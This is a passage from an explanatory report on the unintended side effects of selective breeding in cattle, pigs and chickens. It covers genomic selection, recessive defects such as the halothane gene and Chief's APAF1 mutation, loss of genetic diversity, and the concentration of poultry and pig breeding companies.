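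Misztal and Lourenco's argument about management does not depend on these reports. They explain that the recorded trend in a trait such as fertility combines the harm from selecting on production, the benefit of including the trait in the index, and improvements in management. Genomic selection speeds up the first two but not the third. In the earlier example of a dairy herd, better management exactly offset a genetic loss of 0.3 points a year in the pregnancy rate. If genomic selection doubles that loss, the recorded rate falls by 0.3 points a year even though management is improving as fast as before.

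Farmers can compensate for a breeding side effect for a long time, as they did with declining heat tolerance in American Holsteins. Misztal and Lourenco put the genetic correlation between heat tolerance and milk yield at about −0.4. When hot cows gave less milk and became less fertile, farmers installed better sprinklers and fans. When fertility remained poor, they turned to timed insemination, and when too few cows survived to replace the herd, they used semen sorted to produce mostly female calves. Yet researchers needed no new equipment to estimate heat tolerance for nine million animals, because they could combine existing milk records with weather station data. Selection for fertility and survival had offset only part of the decline.

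### When correlations get worse

A breeder who knows the genetic correlations at the start can still mispredict side effects if selection changes those correlations. Hidalgo, Tsuruta and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in genetic parameters for fitness and growth traits in pigs*, looked for such changes in one line of pigs from the American company Smithfield Premium Genetics. They analysed about 150,000 growth records and 23,000 litter records from 2009 to 2018, in overlapping periods.

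| | 2009–2011 | 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability of growth | 35.1% | 16.5% |
| Genetic correlation of growth with prolificacy | −0.31 | −0.58 |
| Genetic correlation of growth with litter survival | −0.27 | −0.45 |

Gowane and colleagues summarize this as a halved heritability and a correlation that became 50% more negative. Across the study's two measures of growth, the correlations between growth and these two litter traits became 56 to 87% more negative. The correlation between growth and a third litter trait hardly changed.

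Theory predicts part of the fall in heritability, through what geneticists call the Bulmer effect. Selected parents resemble one another more than animals in the whole population do, so their offspring vary less. If selection stops, much of the lost variation returns within a few generations, because the reshuffling of chromosomes breaks up the gene combinations that selection favoured. Stopping selection does not restore variants that have already disappeared from the population.

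The smaller variation in growth also explains much of the change in the correlations. A genetic correlation is the covariance of two traits divided by the product of their standard deviations. Hidalgo and colleagues found that the covariances stayed about the same while the genetic variance of growth fell. If that variance halved and nothing else changed, the correlation would become 41% stronger. Growth would be harder to improve, and each unit gained would reduce litter size by twice as much, because that loss is the covariance divided by the variance of growth.

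Even so, prolificacy and litter survival improved over the period because the company was selecting for them. The stronger conflict made further improvement harder but did not cause a decline. The study covers a single line without a control, and genomic selection took effect only around 2014, after some of the changes had begun.

Genetic correlations also shifted before genomic selection. Hidalgo and colleagues cite Australian data in which the correlation between milk yield and cow survival fell from 0.45 in 1993–94 to −0.15 in 2009–10, though changes in how farmers manage and cull cows may have contributed. They also cite a theoretical result by Itoh (1991), which agrees with the pig results, that selecting on several traits shifts their genetic correlations in an undesirable direction. The loss of heritability varies between populations. Misztal and Lourenco report a fall from 0.30 to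 0.14 for growth in a broiler population, but only from 0.35 to 0.33 for milk yield in American Holsteins.

### Time to harm and time to detection

With shorter generations, breeders still have to wait about five years after a cow's birth to see a fault that appears in her third lactation.

Suppose selection lowers an unrecorded trait by 0.05 standard deviations a generation, as in the earlier example of selecting on milk alone. Assume that people can detect a loss of 0.1 standard deviations and that a loss of 0.2 does serious harm. The loss shows when cows are five years old, and researchers need three more years to collect and analyse the data.

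| | Before genomic selection | With genomic selection |
|---|---|---|
| Generation interval | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Loss per year | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Newborn calves reach a detectable loss | Year 10 | Year 5 |
| Researchers detect it | Year 18 | Year 13 |
| Newborn calves reach a serious loss | Year 20 | Year 10 |
| Loss in newborn calves at detection | 0.18 | 0.26 |

With genomic selection, the trait declines faster, so researchers detect the problem five years sooner. But they detect it three years after the first seriously affected calves are born, instead of two years before. The eight-year delay is an assumption, and researchers would have much earlier warning if the trait showed at birth. Once breeders have records of the trait, they can also use genomic selection to correct the problem faster.

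The gap would be far wider if breeders could select embryos in a laboratory for several generations without raising any animals. *Revolutionize livestock breeding in the future* proposes such a system. With six-month generations, the trait in the example would decline seriously in two years, before any affected cow had entered her third lactation.

Breeders could not select without new records for long, because predictions get worse as the selected animals become more distantly related to those with records. In broilers, Hidalgo Moreno found that accuracy fell by an average of 40% between the offspring and grand-offspring of the reference population. Breeders therefore have to keep collecting records, but only for the traits they already select on.

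### Looking for hidden changes in the data

If correlations change, breeders need to estimate them again every few generations. Older methods cannot handle the DNA data of very large populations, so Gowane and colleagues tested a faster one. It uses DNA and records from two generations to predict the performance of the next, then estimates heritabilities and genetic correlations from how well the predictions match actual performance. With 100,000 simulated animals per generation, the method took 55 minutes and its estimates were close to the true values. With 5,000 per generation, it overestimated the heritability of the fitness trait and underestimated the trait's conflict with production.

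In this simulation, the genetic correlation between production and fitness fell from 0 to about −0.55 in ten generations. The researchers built in this decline by defining fitness so that each generation's gain in production strengthened the conflict between the two traits, so it is not evidence that genomic selection worsens correlations. The simulation tests whether breeders could track such a decline if it happened. The tracking method requires records of both traits and still needs testing on real populations.

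DNA from earlier generations might show whether selection has already changed a trait that breeders are only now starting to record. *Methods to detect selection history in a population under ongoing directional selection* (Jansen, Calus and Wientjes, 2026) tested this on simulated pigs. One method multiplies each marker's change in frequency by its estimated effect on the trait and adds up the results. For a directly selected trait with a heritability of 0.3, it detected selection in at least 98% of runs when the data spanned five or more generations.

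The method nearly always missed side effects. The researchers simulated an unselected trait with a heritability of 0.05. When its genetic correlation with the selected trait was 0.7, the method detected the change in at most 8% of runs. When the correlation was 0.4, it detected the change in at most 4%, and one of those few detections had the wrong direction. A second method found no side effects. Jansen and colleagues simulated selection on the animals' own performance, and they think genomic selection might leave clearer traces. For now, finding no side effects with such a test would be very weak evidence that a trait of low heritability has not been declining.

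### Lost variation and inbreeding

Faster selection can also use up variation that breeders may need later to correct a mistake. *The long-term effects of genomic selection* (Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues, 2022) simulated 50 generations of selection on a single trait. Genomic selection always gave the fastest gains at first. When genes affected the trait independently of one another, its total gain after 50 generations was also higher, at 29.4 genetic standard deviations compared with 27.3 for selection on the animals' own performance. When genes interacted, selection on own performance overtook it after about 45 generations.

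In their follow-up, Wientjes and colleagues (2023) report that genomic selection used up 75 to 83% of the genetic variance, compared with 56 to 60% for selection on own performance. Genomic selection and selection on pedigree records also left the population with five times as many unfavourable variants that every animal carried. Under genomic selection, this was largely because harmful variants spread along with useful genes nearby. The simulations include only one trait, so they cannot show side effects on others. They may also overstate the losses in a programme with many goals. Wageningen University & Research's *The long term effects of genomic selection* notes that a broad index spreads selection across more of the genome, which limits the damage.

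Mark and Sandøe had expected genomic selection to reduce inbreeding if breeders selected no more intensely than before. Without DNA tests, two young brothers have the same predicted merit, so breeders tend to choose whole families. A DNA test can tell the brothers apart. But Mark and Sandøe also foresaw that breeders might use fewer bulls more heavily, which would offset some of the benefit.

Inbreeding has increased faster in several Holstein populations since genomic selection began. Doekes (2020), in *Genomic characterization and conservation of genetic diversity in cattle*, found this in Dutch and Flemish Holsteins. In North American Holsteins, average inbreeding measured from DNA rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016, according to *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*. With a generation interval of three years, this is about 2% a generation. Doekes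 cites a guideline of less than 1%, and preferably less than 0.5%, although it applies to inbreeding calculated from pedigrees. Doublet and colleagues found that the change in inbreeding differed among the three French breeds, so the pattern is not universal.

A limit on inbreeding per generation also allows more inbreeding per year as generations get shorter. At 1% a generation, a herd with a five-year generation interval accumulates about 4% inbreeding in twenty years, and one with a 2.5-year interval accumulates about 8%. Doekes found some evidence, though mixed, that recent inbreeding does more harm than old inbreeding, perhaps because natural selection has had less time to remove the harmful variants that inbreeding exposes.

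## Which side effects could be reversed

Breeders removed one harmful gene from most of the world's pigs in about ten years, but they have no easy way to recover the gene variants missing from commercial chickens. Harm caused by one gene is the easiest to undo, harm caused by many genes takes much longer, and harm is hardest to undo when the population no longer has the variants it needs.

| Harm | Time to find the cause | Remedy | Time to work |
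|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden death in pigs (one gene) | 23 years from first description | DNA test | About 10 years |
| Dead embryos in Holsteins (one gene) | 49 years from the birth of the bull that spread it | DNA test | Carriers fell from 3% to 2% in 5 years |
| Leg disorders in broilers (many genes) | About 40 years of selection | Selection for sound legs | More than 10 years, with no end point |
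| Missing variants in chickens | About 50 years of commercial breeding | Crossing with other breeds | Many generations |
| Lost male lines in Holsteins | Decades | Frozen semen | One generation for the Y chromosome, far longer for other genes |

### The halothane gene in pigs

Pigs with the stress syndrome mentioned earlier can collapse and die after mild stress, such as being loaded onto a lorry, and their meat is often pale and watery. *Porcine Stress Syndrome Gene and Pork Production* (2010) reports that researchers identified the condition in 1968. It became a major economic problem in the 1970s, partly because breeders were selecting strongly for lean meat, according to *Malignant hyperthermia in Sus scrofa (pig)*, an entry in OMIA, a database of inherited animal disorders.

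A pig is susceptible only if it inherits two copies of the gene. Breeders could identify these pigs with halothane, an anaesthetic gas that makes their muscles go rigid, but not pigs with one copy. Around 1980, 12.4% of Finnish Landrace pigs reacted to the gas. Assuming the pigs had mated at random, another 46% carried one copy. If breeders had rejected every pig that reacted, about 7% of the next generation would still have reacted. With a DNA test, they could have bred only from the 42% without the gene and eliminated it in one generation.

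Pig breeders got their test largely as a by-product of medical research. It became possible in 1991, when Canadian human geneticists found the mutation while looking for the cause of a similar disorder in people. A single changed letter of DNA alters one of the 5,035 building blocks of a protein that releases calcium in muscle, and the equivalent change causes the human disorder.

According to OMIA, removing the gene from most pig populations took roughly ten years. Some breeders deliberately kept it because pigs with one copy tend to be leaner, although Virginia Cooperative Extension notes that these pigs also produce more pale, soft pork.

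In a later American study, researchers checked suppliers' claims that the mutation had gone from most commercial herds by testing pigs that had arrived at packing plants dead or unable to walk, along with a random sample of normal pigs. Pork Checkoff, an industry body, reports that the mutation was still present on about 11% of the farms sampled, but in fewer than 3% of the animals. The suppliers had exaggerated, but the mutation was by then too rare to explain most deaths in transport.

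Removing the mutation did not solve every related problem. Some pigs without it also become rigid under halothane and produce meat that loses more fluid, so other genes probably contribute. The mutation also survives in some pigs, including the one whose DNA serves as the standard reference for the species.

### Chief and the lost Holstein calves

Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, had more than 16,000 daughters and over 500,000 granddaughters. About 14% of the DNA in today's Holsteins comes from him. He carried one copy of a mutation in APAF1, a gene that controls normal cell death in developing embryos. An embryo with two copies of the mutation dies, usually between 60 and 200 days into the pregnancy.

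Chief and his daughters were healthy. Calves began to die only when farmers mated his descendants to each other. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 8% of American Holsteins carried the mutation. When two carriers mate, they lose a quarter of their calves, so with random mating the mutation would have ended about one pregnancy in 625. Cows lose calves for many other reasons, so no farmer could have picked out the losses caused by this mutation.

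Researchers found the problem soon after DNA chips for cattle became available. The first commercial chip for testing cattle at about 54,000 places in the genome came out in December 2007, according to *Genomic Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Wiggans, Cole and colleagues, 2016). By 2011 researchers had results for more than 78,000 Holsteins and were looking for stretches of DNA that never occurred in two copies. From the actual matings behind 58,453 tested Holsteins, they calculated that 23 of those animals should have two copies of one stretch on chromosome 5, but they found none, even among all of the more than 78,000. They traced the stretch to Chief, then located the mutation by reading his DNA and that of three of his sons. A later test of 246,773 Holsteins found 5,299 with one copy of the mutation and none with two, although random mating would have produced about 28 with two.

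Researchers estimate that the mutation killed 525,000 calves worldwide over 35 years, at a cost of about $420 million. They put the value of the extra milk from Chief's genes at $30 billion, about 70 times as much.

Both figures are rough. The estimate of dead calves assumes that 4.5% of Holsteins were carriers. At the 8% seen in the 1980s and 1990s, about three times as many would have died each year. The milk estimate leaves out the cost of feeding cows to produce more milk. It also compares Chief with an average bull of 1962, although breeders without Chief would presumably have used another very good one. But if the true loss were three times the estimate and the true benefit a tenth of it, the benefit would still be more than twice the loss. The mutation was a hidden cost that lasted for decades, and Chief was probably still worth using. (This comparison leaves out any other harm from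 selecting for milk or from using one bull so heavily.)

Carriers of Chief's mutation had already fallen to about 3% of American Holsteins by 2010, before breeders could test for it. Selection for fertility may have helped, and other bulls' genes had probably diluted Chief's. Starting from 8% carriers, deaths alone would have taken 25 generations, or more than a century, to halve the mutation's frequency, because a single copy does no harm. If breeders use only bulls that test free of the mutation, its frequency halves every generation, no matter how many cows carry it. They can instead keep a valuable carrier bull for his good genes and avoid mating him to carrier cows. By 2015 carriers were down to 2%.

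### Further recessive defects

More defects of this kind will probably appear. Simianer, Chen and Erbe, in *Animal breeding in the genomics era*, blame dairy breeders' reliance on a few bulls for repeated outbreaks of defects, including BLAD, which disables white blood cells, and CVM, which deforms the spine. They put the effective population size of such breeding programmes at about 50, although the herds contain millions of cows.

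Calf muscle weakness is a more recent case. Affected Holstein calves cannot stand, or lose the ability to stand soon after birth. In 2022 researchers linked the condition to a stretch of chromosome 16, and later work pointed to a mutation in CACNA1S, a gene involved in muscle contraction. Some calves with two copies of the mutation survive, so a search for stretches of DNA that never occur in two copies could easily miss it. Somebody had to notice that the weak calves were related, even though a farmer might reasonably blame a difficult birth or an infection. Breeders can now test for the mutation, but it is too early to say how quickly they will remove it.

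Removing defects also has drawbacks. Meuwissen, Sonesson and colleagues (2020), in *Management of Genetic Diversity in the Era of Genomics*, warn that selecting against many defects at once leaves much less room to select for other traits. It can also reduce diversity. According to Hoard's Dairyman's *Three “young” bulls*, the removal of bulls with BLAD and CVM drove the decline of the bull Ivanhoe's male line. Some defects also have benefits. In Nordic Red cattle, a missing piece of DNA that kills embryos has stayed common because it also raises milk yield.

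### Leg disorders in broilers

When many genes contribute to a disorder, breeders cannot remove it with a single test. Suppose a leg disorder affects 20% of broilers, and susceptibility to it has a heritability of 0.15. If breeders reject every affected bird, about 19% of the next generation will have the disorder. Progress then slows because, as the disorder becomes rarer, fewer of the birds that carry genes for it show symptoms. Reducing it to 5% would take nearly 30 generations.

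Selection for growth can cancel even this slow progress. Suppose breeders also choose the heaviest fifth of the birds, that weight has a heritability of 0.40, and that its genetic correlation with susceptibility is 0.2. Selection for weight then raises susceptibility by about 0.07 standard deviations a generation, while rejecting affected birds lowers it by only 0.05. The disorder becomes more common even though no affected bird breeds. To reverse the trend, breeders need to use records from relatives, give sound legs higher priority, and accept somewhat less growth.

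The company programme that Siegel and colleagues described shows that selecting against side effects can work, since most of the limb disorders it targeted became less common while the birds kept getting heavier. But the data come from a breeding company, which benefits from showing that its birds have sound legs. The data also cover only its breeding stock, not the crossbred descendants that farmers raise.

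Independent data neither confirm nor contradict the improvement. The results of the three British lameness surveys vary too much to show a trend. Lameness is also not the same as the disorders the company recorded. A bird with sound bones may walk badly because it is heavy or has had too little exercise. Repeating Havenstein's X-ray comparison with a current strain and the same 1957 line would be a better test.

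Breeders also have to keep selecting against a polygenic harm after they have corrected it. Leg disorders can return if breeders relax selection against them while still selecting for growth, whereas the halothane gene cannot return to a herd that has lost it unless somebody brings in a carrier. Dairy fertility, which American breeders at first expected to need about forty years to restore, can likewise decline again. Relaxing selection for growth does not reliably fix the problem either, since some laboratory lines drifted back towards their old weight and others did not.

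### Missing variants in commercial chickens

Selection can only use genetic variants that some animals still carry. Muir, Wong and colleagues (2008), in *Genome-wide assessment of worldwide chicken SNP genetic diversity*, tried to measure how many of these variants were missing from commercial chickens. They tested 2,580 birds at 2,551 places where chicken DNA varies. Of these birds, 1,440 came from four companies that together supplied over 90% of the world's commercial meat chickens and about 40% of its laying hens.

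Muir and colleagues had no DNA from the ancestral population, so they estimated how common each variant had been in it. When a population splits into separate groups, chance makes a variant more common in some and rarer in others, but its average frequency across many groups should stay close to the original. They averaged over commercial, experimental and traditional breeds, and corrected for the known markers being mostly common variants. They concluded that at least half of the ancestral variants were missing from the commercial lines.

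Most of the missing variants were rare. If a breed starts from 40 birds, a variant carried on 1% of the ancestral chromosomes has a 45% chance of being left out, while one carried on 30% will almost certainly be included. Rare variants also contribute very little to the differences between birds, so a population can lose half of its variants but only about 10% of its total variation. This helps explain how breeders could keep increasing broilers' growth rate for decades despite a narrow genetic base. Muir and colleagues expected growth and egg production to keep improving. They worried more about resistance to a new disease, which might depend on a single rare variant.

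The companies could not recover the missing genetic variants by pooling their birds. Muir and colleagues estimate that if the companies crossed all their lines, the combined population would still lack about half of the ancestral variants. Most of the loss occurred when the industry chose to build on a few breeds, such as White Leghorns for white eggs and Cornish for the fathers of broilers. They estimate that modern breeding added less than 5 percentage points of inbreeding.

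If so, this is only a minor side effect of strong selection, but the cause is disputed. *Genetics of adaptation in modern chicken* also finds fewer rare variants in commercial birds than in wild ones, especially in layers, but attributes this to recent selective breeding. A comparison of wild and commercial birds measures the total loss, and cannot easily separate the effect of choosing the founding breeds from the effect of what happened afterwards. Muir and colleagues' estimate addresses this more directly, though it depends on a reconstructed ancestor.

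Some of the missing variants survive elsewhere. In *Artificial selection footprints in indigenous and commercial chicken genomes*, indigenous chickens had the most rare variants and commercial chickens the fewest. But a single local breed may be a poor reserve. *Genome-Wide SNP Analysis Reveals the Population Structure and the Conservation Status* compared 23 local Italian breeds with four commercial stocks and found generally less diversity within each local breed. Inbreeding ranged from 12% in one breed to 61% in another. Small flocks also lose variants by chance, and each breed may have kept different ones, so conservationists need to keep many breeds.

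### Lost male lines and frozen semen

More than 99% of the Holstein bulls used for artificial insemination in the United States descend through the male line from two bulls born in the 1950s, according to *Reconstitution and modernization of lost Holstein male lineages* (Dechow, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The trade magazine The Bullvine places Chief in one of these two lines. The evidence comes from the pedigrees of 62,897 bulls born between 1950 and 2013, which Yue, Dechow and Liu (2015) examined in *A limited number of Y chromosome lineages*.

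The loss of male lines is less serious than it sounds, because two bulls supplied nearly all the Y chromosomes but far less of everything else. Only the Y chromosome passes unchanged from father to son, while the other chromosomes also come from mothers and mix in every generation. Hoard's Dairyman doubts that the small number of male lines matters much to breeders. It could matter if the lost Y chromosomes carried useful variants for male fertility, which researchers could study only in bulls that had those chromosomes.

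Dechow and colleagues found semen from two lost lines in the American national gene bank. They used it to fertilize eggs from some of the best modern females, producing seven bulls and eight heifers. Dairy Herd Management's *Could Bulls Descending From the 1800s Help Alleviate Inbreeding?* reports that after one generation, the new bulls were about average for total economic merit. They had high genetic merit for fertility and near-average merit for fat and protein, but lower merit for udders and body shape.

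The quick recovery came largely from the mothers. AI developers can reload a saved copy of a model, but frozen semen supplies only half of a calf's genes, and a living cow supplies the rest. If breeders mate the new bulls to modern cows again, the old bull's share of the chromosomes other than the Y falls to a quarter, and after five generations in total it is about 3%. The Y chromosome would survive intact in a bull that was otherwise almost entirely modern. Hoard's Dairyman (2020) reports that Dechow called bringing the old diversity into today's Holsteins "a long-term prospect with no guarantee of success".

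### Why restoring a variant does not restore a population

Old semen is most useful when breeders change their goals. The Dutch gene bank holds semen from 5,457 Holstein bulls, and researchers calculated how much these bulls could add to a modern breeding programme. Recent bulls scored much better on the current index, so the gene bank bulls would add almost nothing to a programme that used it, unless breeders cared a great deal about diversity. If breeders selected only for fertility, bulls from the gene bank would provide about 90% of the fathers' genetic contribution to the next generation. Some of the old bulls were born before the most intense selection for milk and had the fertility that later bulls lost.

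The semen bank usually has only about 25 doses per bull. A few hundred calves cannot replace a national herd, so the old genes would have to spread over several generations, and they will spread only if breeders keep choosing the animals that carry them. No breeder would select dairy cows for fertility alone. Leroy, Danchin-Burge and Verrier (2011), in *Impact of the use of cryobank samples in a selected cattle breed*, simulated a breed with two conflicting traits and found that stored semen helped the neglected trait only when breeders also made major changes. If the index still favours milk above all, breeders who use it will select against the old bulls' descendants for the same reason they selected against the bulls' relatives.

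Recovering one rare variant from a traditional chicken breed would also take time. The first cross with a commercial line would be half traditional and grow far too slowly to sell. Breeders would have to cross its descendants back to the commercial line, keeping only birds with the variant. After five of these backcrosses, about 1.6% of the birds' DNA would come from the traditional breed on average, although the share would usually be higher near the variant. The commercial line would have gone through six more generations of selection by then. If all the new carriers descended from one or two birds, breeders would also have created another bottleneck around the variant.

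The variant may also work less well alongside the genes of modern animals. Meuwissen and colleagues point out that generations of selection can build up combinations of genes that work well together, and that large random changes in gene frequencies can break up these combinations. A gene bank that stores many animals from the same population preserves more of them than one that stores a few interesting variants. But the combinations start to break up once breeders cross the stored animals with modern ones.

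## A few companies breed most of the world's poultry and pigs

Who owns the breeding stock partly determines how far a side effect spreads and how soon anyone corrects it. In Scandinavia, thousands of dairy farmers own the company that breeds their cattle, while most chicken farmers raise birds bred by one of two large companies.

### Who supplies the breeding stock

The American meat company Tyson Foods owns Cobb-Vantress, which breeds the Cobb broiler. Its rival is the EW Group, a German family business that owns Hubbard and Aviagen, which breeds the Ross broiler. The EW Group also breeds laying hens through Hy-Line and Novogen, which it bought in December 2021, according to ETC Group. Its main competitor in laying hens is Hendrix Genetics of the Netherlands.

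Most published market shares come from two campaign groups that oppose this concentration: GRAIN, in *Top 10 agribusiness giants* (2025), and ETC Group, in *Top 10 Agribusiness Giants* (2026).

| Stock | Main suppliers | Combined share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers, world | Tyson, EW Group | About 90% | GRAIN |
| Broilers, United States | Tyson, EW Group | 98% | Plaintiffs in a lawsuit |
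| Broilers, Brazil | Tyson, EW Group | 95% | An academic working paper |
| Laying hens, world | EW Group, Hendrix | About 90% | GRAIN |
| Pigs, world | Genus, Topigs Norsvin, DanBred, Hendrix, Axiom | 51% of sales | Mostly the companies' own revenue figures, divided by a market researcher's estimate |

None of these figures is precise. The American figure comes from consumers suing over chicken prices, who had a reason to stress concentration. GRAIN concedes that exact shares are hard to calculate, because most of the companies are private and Tyson does not report its genetics sales separately. But the shares for broilers are so high that even a large error would leave two companies in control. There seem to be no reliable shares for turkeys. The industry geneticist Flock writes only that a few primary breeders supply the world, and Aviagen is one of them.

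Pig breeding is less concentrated, though how much less depends on the measure. Hendrix has 6% of sales but says that 15% of the world's pigs come from its programmes. Genus, a British company, has 20% of sales, and by some estimates its herds fathered a third of all commercially farmed pigs. The 15% and one-third figures may include pigs that descend only partly from the companies' herds. Some large producers, such as Smithfield, also breed their own pigs.

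China is trying to depend less on foreign breeders. Three Chinese companies now have nearly 30% of the country's broiler market, and the government wants China to be self-sufficient in pig breeding by 2035. Chinese breeding programmes could eventually give researchers separately selected animals to compare with the dominant strains, if the breeders choose different goals and publish their results.

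### Why so few companies are left

Faunalytics' *Multinational Control Of Poultry Production In Southern Africa* counts more than 26 major poultry breeding companies in 1981. *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding* (2023), by Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues at Aviagen, explains the industry's mergers from the company's point of view. Early companies typically sold a single type of bird, so they could lose their customers when the market changed. From the 1980s they also had to spend much more on research, and many merged.

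Crossbreeding protected the companies that survived. A commercial broiler usually descends from three or four pure lines, which the breeding company keeps to itself. If farmers bred from their broilers, the chicks would vary and lose some of the extra vigour that comes from crossing, so farmers buy new birds. A competitor cannot easily rebuild the pure lines from the crossbred birds on farms. *Broiler genetics and the future outlook* describes the four-way cross as how the remaining breeders protect their investment.

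### From a few thousand birds to billions

Breeders call the structure of the industry a pyramid. They do all the selection in the pure lines at the top, and the generations below multiply and combine the results. Pym gives these approximate numbers for the whole world, which date from 2008:

| Level | Meat chickens | Laying hens |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lines | Thousands | Thousands |
| Great-grandparents | Tens of thousands | Tens of thousands |
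| Grandparents | 10 million | 1 million |
| Parents | 400 million | 50 million |
| Birds on farms | 45 billion | 5.4 billion |

The top of the pyramid may be wider than this. A 1999 estimate cited by Engormix put the number of pedigree broilers in the industry at about 400,000, though that may include birds that breeders tested and rejected. Either way, each bird at the top has many descendants. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* models a programme in which 2,400 hens and 240 cocks lead to 500 million laying hens, or about 190,000 for each breeding bird. *Salmonella control in poultry flocks and its public health impact* gives a theoretical maximum of 280,000 broilers or 300,000 laying hens from one elite female.

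A change at the top of the breeding pyramid takes four years to reach farms because there are four generations above the broiler, and each takes about a year.

Suppose a company that breeds half the world's broilers unknowingly makes all its lines prone to some disease. The first affected broilers hatch in year 4. Farmers and vets identify the cause within a year, and the company immediately replaces the affected birds at the top of its breeding pyramid. The replacements' descendants take another four years to reach farms, so affected broilers keep hatching until year 9. At 22.5 billion a year, about 110 billion affected chickens will have hatched. One year is an optimistic assumption for detection, since the side effects of broiler breeding have usually taken decades to recognize.

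A broiler gets about a quarter of its genes from each of four pure lines, so if a polygenic trait changes in only one line, the broiler inherits about a quarter of the change. A recessive disease found in only one line cannot appear in the broilers. Crossing therefore protects farm birds from many breeding mistakes, but it also makes the diluted faults harder to notice on farms.

In some countries, a single business links the top of the breeding pyramid to local farms. Nippon Chunky has been the exclusive supplier of Ross breeding stock in Japan for nearly 60 years, according to The Poultry Site's *Aviagen and Nippon Chunky strengthen long-term relationship in Japan* (2026), which reproduces a company announcement. *Mapping the flow of commercial broiler day-old chicks in Kenya* found only one farm in the country with grandparent stock. That farm imports Hubbard chicks from Europe and sends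 75% of the chicks it produces to other African countries.

### A faulty rooster in 2014

One such mistake occurred in the United States, where Aviagen's standard Ross male was at the time an ancestor of up to 25% of meat chickens. Sanderson Farms, a large customer, noticed that fewer eggs were hatching and checked its hatchery temperatures and corn before suspecting the birds. According to Reuters' *Fertility problem hits U.S. chicken supply, lifts prices* (2014), Aviagen acknowledged that a genetic change had made the roosters very sensitive to overfeeding. The overfed roosters grew fat and mated less. Aviagen did not disclose what it had changed.

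The damage was small. About 17% of the eggs failed to hatch, compared with the usual 15%, which means 2.4% fewer chicks. If every flock with Ross fathers had the same loss, national output fell by about 0.6%. Most of the chicken shortage that year probably came from producers cutting their breeding flocks when feed became expensive in 2011.

The correction was also fast. Aviagen's scientists visited Sanderson in the autumn of 2013, and Sanderson expected to finish switching to a different Ross male by the autumn of 2014. If Aviagen had bred the fault out of the pure lines instead, farmers would have waited at least four years for the benefit. Aviagen could avoid that wait only because it had another male to offer.

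A customer detected the fault because it depended on how farms fed the birds. Something similar had happened with sores on broilers' feet. Burnside and Neeteson, also at Aviagen, write in *Developments in welfare of parent stock and commercial broilers* that the company originally examined feet only in its pedigree birds, which live in very clean houses. Sores then appeared in commercial flocks, and the families with the best feet in the clean houses did not always have the best feet on farms. Aviagen now also tests siblings of its pedigree birds in commercial conditions, and breeds only from families that do well in both places.

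### What outsiders can check

Customers can notice a problem, but they can't easily tell whether a trait has been declining for decades, because that requires comparing current birds with unselected ones. Aviagen can do this privately, using populations it has kept without selection since 1972 and 1996. Outsiders have to rely on a few old university flocks, such as the one in Georgia.

Flock recalls that his company stopped keeping unselected controls because its predictions of progress had proved accurate and it found random sample tests more useful. In these tests, an independent station raises hens from competing companies side by side. The tests help farmers choose between strains, but they cannot reveal a side effect that appears in every company's birds at once, as side effects in broilers have tended to.

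The companies publish a good deal about their breeding goals. Aviagen's staff write that they measure more than forty traits on each pedigree bird, and that over a third of the emphasis in breeding the Ross 308 is on welfare traits. But nobody outside the company can check how it applies these weights. Canadian Poultry Magazine reported that EFSA lacked the solid data it needed to work out how much selection had improved broilers' welfare, and that it asked for systematic monitoring. The European Commission later concluded that legislation on broiler genetics was not needed at that stage.

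Neeteson and colleagues cite a study of EU policy options which found that directly regulating breeding goals would probably slow progress on welfare or drive breeding work abroad. The study favoured a compulsory scheme to collect and publish data from slaughterhouses or farms. This conclusion is convenient for a breeding company, but the proposal is good because buyers and researchers could compare the health of different strains without seeing any breeder's selection index. The data would still mix the effects of genetics and husbandry, and slaughterhouse records would miss birds that die on farms and any problem that all strains share.

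### Correcting a fault from the top

The breeding pyramid can spread remedies as well as mistakes. After ascites became common in broilers near sea level, breeders began measuring the oxygen in their birds' blood and the level of a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, then selecting birds with stronger hearts and lungs. Pym reports that ascites has greatly decreased on farms, even at high altitude. He gives no figures, and better husbandry may have helped. But if he is right, a few companies reduced a disease in billions of birds by testing a tiny fraction of them. Persuading 26 companies to do this would presumably have taken longer.

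Large companies can also afford to record traits that bring in no immediate income. *Characterising the Influence of Genetics on Breast Muscle Myopathies in Broiler Chickens* describes how Aviagen feels the breast of every selection candidate for "wooden breast", a disease that hardens the muscle, and examines the meat of the candidates' siblings after slaughter. The company also skipped a stage of the pyramid to produce some of its future broilers early and check whether selection was working. In a talk reported by WATTAgNet, Siegel said that mergers had reduced the number of strains available to producers but might concentrate resources on selection.

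But that money depends on sales. Flock points out that turkey breeding costs more per bird than broiler breeding and earns less, so he expected slower progress in turkeys. A small market with few breeders may have the disadvantages of concentration without enough income to pay for thorough health records.

The number of companies does not determine how much variety their birds have. Aviagen and Hubbard keep over 50 lines that differ in growth, body shape and feed efficiency, so one owner may hold more variety than several old single-product companies did. But the owner decides which lines to keep, and even pooling every company's birds would not recover the gene variants missing from commercial chickens.

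### Farmer-owned dairy breeding

Poultry breeding used to look more like dairy breeding. In the 1930s, American states supervised the performance records of private poultry breeders, and Canada, Britain and the Netherlands had national schemes. Neeteson and colleagues compare these with the programmes that tested dairy bulls by their daughters' performance. The dairy programmes survived, and in the Nordic countries farmers own the companies that run them.

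Dairy breeding also has a much flatter pyramid. Farmers buy a bull's semen to inseminate ordinary cows, then milk the bull's daughters. The daughters' records go into national databases, so if they are infertile or ill, the farmers who bear the cost supply the evidence. Outsiders can use the data too. American researchers used it to rank bulls on old selection indexes, which nobody outside the companies could do with broilers.

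However, open records did not prevent the long decline in American cows' fertility or the spread of Chief's lethal mutation. Farmer ownership may have done more than open data to broaden the Nordic indexes, but a cooperative elsewhere might not have the same success without the Nordic medicine rules and health records.

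## Wrong objectives or costs passed on to the animals

A farmer can sell a lame chicken for about as much as a healthy one, provided it reaches slaughter weight. So breeders may have got roughly what they wanted, while the harm fell on the animals. If that is right, much of the breeding record is evidence about people's incentives and has little bearing on the danger of optimizing a proxy.

### Two readings of the same harm

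The side effects could reflect a mistaken objective, meaning that breeders did worse by their own standards because their index left out something that mattered to them. They could instead reflect a passed-on cost, meaning that breeders chose an index that suited them and left out a cost that fell on somebody else. Economists call such a cost an externality.

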